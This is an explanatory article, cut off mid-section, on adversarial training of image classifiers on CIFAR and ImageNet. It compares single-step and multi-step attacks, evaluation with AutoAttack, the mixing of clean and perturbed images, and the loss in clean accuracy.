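# Adversarial augmentation with single-step attacks: the cost in clean accuracy, the difference between datasets, and transfer to new attacks

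## Background: perturbed images, the single-step attack and how robustness is measured

Adversarial augmentation, which most of the literature calls adversarial training, is a method of training image classifiers, neural networks that assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. During training, an algorithm alters the images to increase the network's error, and the network learns from the altered images with their original labels. Ordinary augmentation crops, flips or shifts images because photographs naturally vary in those ways, while adversarial augmentation uses changes that rarely occur by chance.

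The method is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network misclassifies even though they differ only slightly from an image it classifies correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported them in 2013. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the colour values of a picture by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, classified it differently.

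An algorithm can compute such a change in one step or in many. Single-step adversarial training, which many papers call fast adversarial training, uses one gradient per image to compute the change and takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training. Multi-step training takes several times more computation than that. Both usually lower a network's accuracy on unaltered photographs, and how much robustness they add depends on the dataset and the attack.

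### The images and the perturbation budget

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs that Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Each holds 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 5,000 training images per class. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, with 500 training images per class. Its classes are also more similar to one another. They form 20 groups of five, such as maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

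A pixel in these images consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs usually divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that an attack may make, and it needs a rule for measuring the size of a change. The usual rule is the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the list. (Other norms, such as l1 and l2, add up the changes in different ways.)

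The usual l∞ budget on the CIFAR datasets is 8/255, which some papers write as ε = 8. Each colour value may rise or fall by up to eight of the 255 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values cannot drop below zero. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, and an attack normally changes nearly all of them.

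### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class; the standard choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image by the worst loss within the budget:

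min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct class, and L is the loss. The change to the image is δ, and ‖δ‖∞ is its l∞ norm. E is the average over the distribution of images and labels from which the training set is sampled. The inner maximum describes an attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer part describes training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under this worst change.

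The formula is appealing because it covers every attack within the budget. If the worst loss on an image is small enough, no permitted change can fool the network on that image, whatever algorithm an attacker uses. But this guarantee requires finding the exact maximum, which is NP-hard for neural networks, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, so no efficient general method is known. Each image also has its own maximisation problem, and the solution shifts whenever the weights change. Every practical method therefore approximates the inner maximum, and the methods differ mainly in how much computation they use.

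Once a method has produced some δ, the program holds it fixed, computes the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and updates the weights as in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. Under the theorem, the gradient at the true inner maximum also gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. The theorem requires an exact maximum and a smoother function than a typical network, so it does not strictly apply, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

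### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, approximates the inner maximum with a single gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues obtained it by treating the loss near the image as a straight line. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list of 3,072 numbers that give the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value rises. Then, for small δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

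The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the task is to make g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. The l∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately, which makes the problem easy. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε; where gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the coordinate adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The solution is therefore

δ = ε·sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁

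where ‖g‖₁, the l1 norm of the gradient, is the sum of its absolute values.

For an image with only three colour values, a gradient g = (3, −1, 0.5) and a budget ε = 0.1, FGSM gives δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The predicted gain in loss is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45, which equals ε times the l1 norm of the gradient, 4.5. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the third value moves as far as the first although its gradient is a sixth as large. This maximises the predicted gain under an l∞ limit, because moving one value doesn't reduce how far another can move. A change proportional to the gradient, scaled to the same limit, would be about (0.1, −0.033, 0.017) and would gain only 0.34.

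The sum also explains why changes too faint to notice can cause so many errors. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the predicted gain is about 96 times the average size of a gradient entry. Random noise of the same strength has no such effect, because its positive and negative effects on the loss cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range. After ordinary training, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM-altered digits. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or higher, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

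FGSM relies on local linearity, the assumption that the loss around an image follows its straight-line approximation throughout the region the budget allows. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise such a model's error from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling 3s from 7s. There is no such guarantee for a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion state that FGSM is certain to find the worst change if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region.

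When the loss is curved, a full-size step can overshoot and lower it. Suppose that moving one colour value by δ changes the loss by 3δ − 40δ². The slope at the start is 3, so with ε = 0.1 FGSM moves the full 0.1, and the linear estimate of the gain is 0.3. But the loss falls by 0.1, which makes the image easier to classify correctly. The largest increase, about 0.056, comes at δ = 0.0375. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) makes the general point that one large step may fail to increase the loss even though small steps in the same direction would.

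*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at edges, and the study counted the pieces along a line leading away from an image. The image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did. The assumption of linearity is therefore not literally true, but it can still be good enough in practice because FGSM only needs the signs of the slopes to stay mostly right. In one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's training runs on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a ten-step attack produced at most 1.05 times the average loss of FGSM for roughly the first 23 epochs (passes through the training set). The approximation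 then failed abruptly, an event known as catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks collapses while robustness to the training attack persists.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with curvature by recomputing the gradient as it goes. It usually begins at a random point inside the permitted region and repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

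The symbol xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and α is a step size smaller than ε. "Clip" moves any colour value more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, which is the projection in "projected gradient descent". Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Without clipping, seven such steps could change a value by 14, which exceeds the budget.

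On the curved example above, steps of 0.025 from the original image work well. The first step reaches δ = 0.025, where the slope is still positive. The second reaches 0.05, where the slope is negative, so the next step goes back to 0.025. At both points the loss is 0.05 higher than at the start, close to the largest possible increase of 0.056.

PGD can also miss the true maximum, since the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence is good for the networks they tested, but it doesn't rule out isolated peaks that PGD never reaches. Later work found attacks that beat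 plain PGD.

Each attack step adds a forward pass and a backward pass to training. A forward pass runs an image through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass works back through the network to get the gradient. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch of images. FGSM training needs two of each, one pair to build the altered images and one to update the weights, so an epoch takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs, as Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) note in *Fast is better than free*. PGD with N steps needs N + 1 pairs, so PGD-10, the ten-step version, needs eleven, compared with two for FGSM.

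Measured training times depend on the settings and the software. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each method, using a shared codebase. FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and PGD training took 6,954, about 3.5 times as long. Peak memory use was nearly equal.

### How the two methods developed

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples, but they found them with a computationally intensive optimisation that had to run repeatedly during training. FGSM avoided this optimisation, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it in 2014 for the first practical adversarial training, on a mixture of clean and altered digits.

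Single-step training showed its weakness on larger problems. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a relative of FGSM that pushes an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Under that one-step attack, with a budget of 8/255, the network classified 74.5% of the validation images correctly, but only 3.0% under the iterative version of the same attack. They found no benefit from training on iterative examples and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

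In 2017, Mądry and colleagues got multi-step training to work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using PGD and high-capacity networks. PGD training then became the standard, and for a few years most researchers regarded FGSM training as a failure. Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM training in 2020, starting the single step from a random point inside the permitted region. In six minutes they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, a level that had taken about 80 hours in the 2017 work. Much of that reduction in time came from general speed-ups unrelated to the attack. With the same speed-ups, seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%, while the best single-step run took 12 minutes and reached 46.1%.

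Many single-step methods followed, most of them designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Pan and Yao compare more than twenty training methods, nearly all of them fast ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) propose adjusting the size of the single step to the curvature of the loss, and write that catastrophic overfitting is still not fully understood.

### Measuring accuracy with and without an attack

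Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated budget. An attacker may leave an image unchanged, so an image that the network already misclassifies counts against both measures, and true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists within the budget, but a failed attack may have missed one. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same weights and budget, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

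Weak attacks misled the field for years by making networks look more robust than they were. Many early defences turned out to depend on gradient masking, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts. The networks' gradients no longer pointed towards the changes that would fool them, so gradient-based attacks failed, but the networks were no harder to fool and stronger attacks later succeeded. PGD can also fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size, which can be chosen badly, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network's confidence in its answer is very high, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's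 output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the network's decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- A second run of Auto-PGD uses a loss built from ratios of output scores, which rescaling cannot affect, and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
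- FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein retested 49 published networks this way, excluding defences that contain randomness. All but one scored lower than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. The exception differed from its reported score by 0.03 points. Three CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 show the range: the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the single-step network of Wong and colleagues, and a 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang.

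| Accuracy, % | PGD training (2017) | Single-step training (2020) | Wang–Zhang defence (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.14 | 83.34 | 92.80 |
| Robust, as first reported | 47.04 | 46.06 | 58.6 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 45.90 | 59.09 |
| Auto-PGD, score ratios | 44.28 | 43.22 | 33.61 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 43.74 | 31.19 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 53.32 | 64.22 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 44.04 | 43.21 | 29.35 |

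The two adversarially trained networks lost about three points each, so the single-step network's robustness was real and less than a point below that of the PGD-trained one. The Wang–Zhang defence's robust accuracy fell by half. Its accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy agrees well with the original report, so an improved PGD alone would not have exposed the problem. The combined figure is lower than the figure for any single attack because different attacks succeeded on different images.

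AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, ranks networks by it. AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on a network's robustness, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences. For single-step methods, the choice of test can reverse a ranking. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, a single-step method called SSAT scored 52.4% under PGD-10, four points above standard PGD training, but 38.3% under AutoAttack, six points below it.

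## Mixing clean and perturbed images in training

The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues uses only perturbed images in training, each with the worst change that the attack could find. The older practice, which Goodfellow and colleagues followed with images of digits, is to train on clean and perturbed images together, which is augmentation in the narrow sense. Clean images are kept in the batch in the hope of losing less clean accuracy, since most of the images that the network will process in use are clean.

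### The weighted loss

In its simplest form, the loss for an image is a weighted average:

α·L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·L(θ, x + δ, y)

The first term is the loss on the clean image and the second is the loss on its perturbed copy. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 gives fully adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.5. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also uses equal weights, with a 20-step PGD attack. The method in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only selected images in each batch and adds a clean loss over the whole batch, with an adjustable weight.

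The value of α sets the weight of clean and perturbed errors in each update. With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient for the correct class's output score is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives that class. Suppose the network gives the correct class 90% on a clean image and 20% on its perturbed copy, so that the gradients are 0.1 and 0.8 before weighting. Even with α = 0.8, the perturbed copy contributes twice as much as the clean image (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, against 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). A small weight on perturbed images can therefore change a network substantially.

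Kurakin and colleagues used a version in which the number of perturbed images and their weight vary separately. In a batch of m images, k perturbed ones take the place of their clean originals, and each counts λ times as much as a clean image:

Loss = [ sum of clean losses + λ · (sum of perturbed losses) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

Their usual settings were m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3. Half the images were perturbed, but they carried only 23% of the total weight (4.8/20.8). Replacing images this way also saves computation. With a single-step attack, perturbing half the batch takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, instead of twice as much.

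### The mixing ratio on ImageNet

The best-known test of the ratio dates from 2016. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, on ImageNet with different values of k, using their one-step attack towards the least likely class. They drew a new budget for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only to changes of that size. The same one-step attack supplied the test:

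| Perturbed images in a batch of 32 | Clean accuracy, % | Robust at 2/255, % | Robust at 8/255, % | Robust at 16/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| 16 | 77.6 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| 24 | 77.1 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| 32 | 76.3 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 75.8 |

The first four perturbed images produced most of the gain in robust accuracy, raising it by more than 40 points at 8/255, and left clean accuracy unchanged. If λ stayed at 0.3 in these runs, those four images made up about 4% of the weight in the training loss. Going from 16 perturbed images to 32 changed robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points, which is about the sampling error of a test on 50,000 images, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Kurakin and colleagues reported an extra drop in clean accuracy of up to 1% and chose an even split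 of clean and perturbed images as a reasonable compromise.

This result is mostly of historical interest because the test used the same attack as the training. The table shows how easily a network learns to resist one single-step attack, but it can't show which ratio of clean to perturbed images is best against a stronger attack, such as the iterative version that defeated the network.

### Label leaking

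When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM instead, accuracy was 88.7% on adversarial images at 8/255 and 76.6% on clean images. The first figure overstates the model's robustness, because true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

They traced the effect to the label inside the attack. FGSM computes its gradient from the loss for the true class, so the perturbation depends on the answer that the network is supposed to find. The dependence is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a list of weights w. The FGSM perturbation is then

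δ = −y·ε·sign(w)

Every image of one class receives the same pattern, and every image of the other class receives its negative, so anyone who recognises the pattern can tell the label without looking at the photograph. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that a one-step perturbation is still simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to recognise it. They called this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when the attack did not use it.

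Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier had also leaked labels. At a budget of 0.3, it leaked 79 labels in a test set of 10,000, too few to offset the errors the attack caused, so nobody had noticed. Label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks, perhaps because their output is more varied.

It also disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label, but some of these attacks trained the network much better than others. Kurakin and colleagues compared several after 90,000 training steps, testing with ordinary FGSM at 8/255. Training with FGSM steps away from the predicted class, instead of the true one, gave 40.9% accuracy, only slightly above the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training. Steps towards a random class gave 76.5%, and towards the least likely class 76.2%. They recommended these two for training and advised against testing with any one-step attack that uses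 the true label.

### What clean images cost in robustness

With multi-step attacks, the choice between mixed and fully perturbed batches is closer to a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested whether PGD training lowers clean accuracy only because it leaves out clean images. They compared CIFAR-10 networks trained on half-clean, half-adversarial batches with networks trained on fully adversarial batches. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, including clean images raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 points. At 4/255, the gain was 1.7 points and the loss 2.2.

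At 8/255, mixing raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% and lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. The half-and-half network was still more than seven points below the 92.2% of ordinary training, so the lack of clean images explains only part of the drop. Tsipras and colleagues describe the robustness loss as roughly proportional to the gain in clean accuracy. On MNIST, the trade-off was sometimes better. With an l∞ budget of 0.3, mixing raised clean accuracy from 97.4% to 99.2% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

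On ImageNet, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can be far worse. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer network with a 30-step attack and a large perturbation budget of 16/255, then tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at randomly chosen classes. Training on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images gave 20.9% robust accuracy. This rose as they removed clean images, reaching 39.2% when none were left.

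They blamed batch normalisation, a type of layer that appears dozens of times in many image classifiers. For each internal feature, the layer subtracts the mean over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. During training it also keeps running averages of these statistics, which the network uses at test time. If a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on perturbed ones, the layer subtracts 2 in an evenly mixed batch, which suits neither kind. This finding contradicts the earlier advice of Kurakin and colleagues, who recommended putting both kinds in every batch because their network used batch normalisation.

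Two tests supported Xie and Yuille's explanation. When they kept separate normalisation statistics for clean and perturbed images and used the perturbed-image statistics at test time, robust accuracy recovered to 38.3% with all the clean images still in training. Another type of normalisation, which works on each image alone, gave 39.0%. The problem did not arise at a budget of 8/255, and they cite other work in which mixed training remained effective on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They suggest that clean and perturbed images differ less in those settings.

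The strength of the training attack also matters more in a mixed batch. When Xie and Yuille cut the training attack from 30 steps to five, robust accuracy fell by 3.3 points with fully perturbed training, but it fell to about zero with mixed training and shared statistics.

Mixing in a small share of single-step examples has the same weakness on small images. *Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) combined pairs of photographs into new training images and perturbed each source photograph, in one step, with a probability of 10%. On CIFAR-100, the perturbations left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 84.0%. Accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 rose from 36.3% to 52.8%, but accuracy under seven steps of PGD was only 9.8%.

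Kim and colleagues also varied the probability of perturbing an image on Tiny-ImageNet, testing with FGSM at 4/255. Raising it from 0 to 10% increased FGSM accuracy from 7.3% to 13.9% and clean accuracy slightly, to 62.8%. Raising it to 30% increased FGSM accuracy to 20.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 59.5%. As on ImageNet, clean accuracy barely changed with the first perturbed images and fell more as their share grew.

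### The clean share on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

A newer experiment varies the share of clean images on both CIFAR datasets under one training scheme. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026), Hou and Liu trained a single network for several perturbation budgets. For each training example, they draw a budget of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 (out of 255), where 0 means a clean image, and the attack looks for the worst change within that budget. The network also receives the budget as an input, which a small added module turns into a scale and a shift for the network's internal features.

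Hou and Liu set the probability of a clean image to M/(M + 4), for M from 1 to 4, and divided the remaining probability equally among the four other budgets. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, after 200 epochs. They tested the network against PGD-20.

| Clean share of training | CIFAR-10, clean, % | CIFAR-10, 8/255, % | CIFAR-100, clean, % | CIFAR-100, 8/255, % |
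|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (M = 1) | 92.1 | 43.5 | 64.5 | 18.0 |
| 33% (M = 2) | 92.8 | 44.9 | 66.2 | 17.6 |
| 43% (M = 3) | 93.9 | 45.2 | 68.0 | 18.2 |
| 50% (M = 4) | 93.6 | 44.2 | 68.7 | 18.0 |

Raising the share of clean images from 20% to 50% added 1.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy had been further below that of ordinary training. Ordinary training reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 75.4% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy showed no clear trend. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, gained 0.7 and 3.2 points of clean accuracy from the same change. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.3% to 43.7% on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-100. Hou and Liu conclude that a moderate share of clean images is best overall.

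These figures overstate the method's value as a defence, because in each test the network received the correct budget. In the CIFAR-10 network with a 43% clean share, the setting for clean images gave 93.9% clean accuracy but only 11.7% under attack at 8/255. With the setting fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy was 87.4% and robust accuracy was 45.2%. A defender won't know the attacker's budget, so the second pair is the fairer one to quote. Both figures in that pair are higher than those of an ordinary PGD-trained network, which had 84.1% clean and 43.1% robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, however, the new network at 8/255 was less robust, with 25.3% accuracy compared with 31.3% for the PGD-trained one. The experiment also doesn't isolate single-step attacks, so it is evidence about mixing in general.

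### When perturbed images raise clean accuracy

Some researchers add perturbed images to training to improve clean accuracy. The idea goes back to the digit experiments, where adversarial training improved ordinary test results. Kurakin and colleagues found that their ImageNet networks lost a little clean accuracy instead. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser by making the training set harder to memorise, so that it helps when a network overfits a small dataset and hurts when a network already struggles to fit a large one. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of training data. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST. As they added data, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss.

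Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, obtained gains on the whole of ImageNet with a method called AdvProp, which gives each kind of image its own batch normalisation. One training step runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of clean images and attacks the network, using an auxiliary set of normalisation layers, to make a perturbed copy of each image.
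2. The clean batch passes through the network with the main normalisation layers, which see only clean images.
3. The perturbed batch passes through the same network with the auxiliary layers. All the other layers are common to both batches.
4. The program adds the two losses and updates the weights.

After training, the network runs on the main layers alone, without the auxiliary ones. The attack is PGD with a small budget, by default five steps at 4/255. The alternatives are four steps at 3/255, three at 2/255, or one at 1/255.

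Xie and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with plain mixing, in which both kinds of image share one set of normalisation layers. For the ResNet family, with the five-step attack, the changes in clean accuracy were:

| ImageNet clean accuracy | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, % | 76.7 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Plain mixing, change in points | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
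| AdvProp, change in points | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Network size also mattered in EfficientNet, a family that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 points for those larger than B4, with B7 rising from 84.5% to 85.2%. Small networks did better with the weak attack. B0 reached 77.6% with one attack step and 77.1% with five, while B7 reached 85.0% with one and 85.2% with five.

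Larger networks have more capacity to overfit, so the pattern fits the regulariser explanation. Xie and colleagues add that large networks may be better at handling clean and perturbed images with one set of features. In support of this, plain mixing took B7 to 85.1%, 0.1 points short of AdvProp. The gain therefore does not always depend on the separate layers, although even the largest ResNet did badly without them.

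AdvProp with K attack steps needs K + 2 forward and backward passes per image, or seven for the five-step version. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) reduces the total computation to that of ordinary training. It perturbs only 20% of each batch, using one step from a random starting point and a budget of 1/255. The pass that computes the attack also supplies a gradient for the weights. The chosen images therefore enter the update twice, once with random noise and once with the finished perturbation, and each version gets half weight. Each epoch still takes 1.2 times the usual computation, so *Fast AdvProp* compensates by training for 87 epochs instead of 105.

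The gains are smaller as well. Mei and colleagues report 76.5% for ResNet-50, up from 76.2%, and 78.6% for ResNet-152, up from 78.3%. ResNet-101 stayed at 77.8%. Perturbing half of the images lowered ResNet-50 to 75.4%, partly because the fixed computing budget then allowed only 70 epochs. Using a single attack step did not itself lower clean accuracy. In their runs of the full AdvProp on ResNet-50, accuracy was 77.5% with one step and 77.0% with five.

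Label leaking occurred again during this work, this time through batch normalisation. The attack and the weight update used the same batch, and normalisation let information pass between the images in it. Training accuracy reached 88.0% on perturbed images, against 73.3% on clean ones. Mei and colleagues shuffled the perturbed images between processors so that each was normalised with different images. This eliminated the suspiciously high accuracy on perturbed images, and validation accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%.

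Both groups trained their classifiers on ImageNet, so gains of this size may not carry over to CIFAR. The gains also don't amount to a defence, because the papers measured robustness on images that no attacker had chosen to fool the network. These were photographs with blur, noise or other corruptions, unusually hard photographs, and images in altered styles. AdvProp improved accuracy on them by more than on the standard test. For example, B7's accuracy on a set of difficult natural photographs rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

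Xie and Yuille's network with separate statistics shows how much the goals of clean accuracy and robustness can conflict. It classified 79.3% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly when it used its clean-image statistics, as AdvProp does. It reached 38.3% accuracy under attack only with the perturbed-image statistics, which lowered its clean accuracy to 64.4%.

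## Why clean accuracy falls, and by how much

Papers on robust training usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but not what the same network would have scored without the defence. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench ranking.

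### The size of the gap

The gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of an undefended model. Choosing the undefended model is the difficult part. *VanillaBench* uses several baselines, including a model with the same architecture as the robust one and the best and median models on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. The table gives the mean gaps for three of the four *VanillaBench* tracks.

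| | CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 98 | 20 | 30 |
| Their mean clean accuracy, % | 87.49 | 91.79 | 73.12 |
| Gap to the best model, points | −12.01 | −7.71 | −17.88 |
| Gap to the median model, points | −11.41 | −7.11 | −9.48 |
| Gap to the same architecture, points | −7.59 | −3.50 | −8.52 |
| Same, exact matches only, points | −7.92 | −4.04 | −8.52 |

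On CIFAR-100, the mean gap to the best model is 29.5 points. The l2 track has the smallest gaps, probably because its budget is milder. It allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, whereas moving every colour value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74.

The choice of baseline matters most on ImageNet, where the gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and the best model is about twice the gap between a robust model and a normally trained one with the same architecture. The best ImageNet model, CoCa, reaches 91.0% and learned from images paired with text, so the larger gap includes differences in architecture and training data as well as the accuracy lost to the defence. The larger gap is relevant to someone choosing between a robust model and the best available one. The same-architecture gap is closer to the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

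Even that figure is approximate, because 94 of the 184 same-architecture comparisons use a related architecture when nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one. For example, WideResNet-70-16, a large network common in robustness research, is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% accuracy. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 l∞ models also trained on extra images, which would have helped an undefended network too. Both differences probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Among the 90 exact matches, only one robust model has higher clean accuracy than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points on ImageNet.

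The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. The top ten models in the CIFAR-10 l∞ ranking have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.85 points below that of the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

Most of these models trained with multi-step attacks, so the averages are a poor guide to single-step training. A better guide is *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares nine single-step methods for training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Clean accuracy ranged from 80.4% to 83.7%. Two ten-step methods in the same comparison reached 82.0% and 82.9%, so taking more attack steps made little difference to clean accuracy. The single-step results are 9 to 13 points below the 93.0% that *VanillaBench*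 lists for an ordinary ResNet-18, and 11 to 15 points below the 95.1% that Hou and Liu obtained with ordinary training.

### Weak features that an attack can reverse

The oldest of the main explanations is that some of the information that makes a classifier accurate is too fragile for a robust classifier to use. Tsipras and colleagues made this precise with an artificial task that has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

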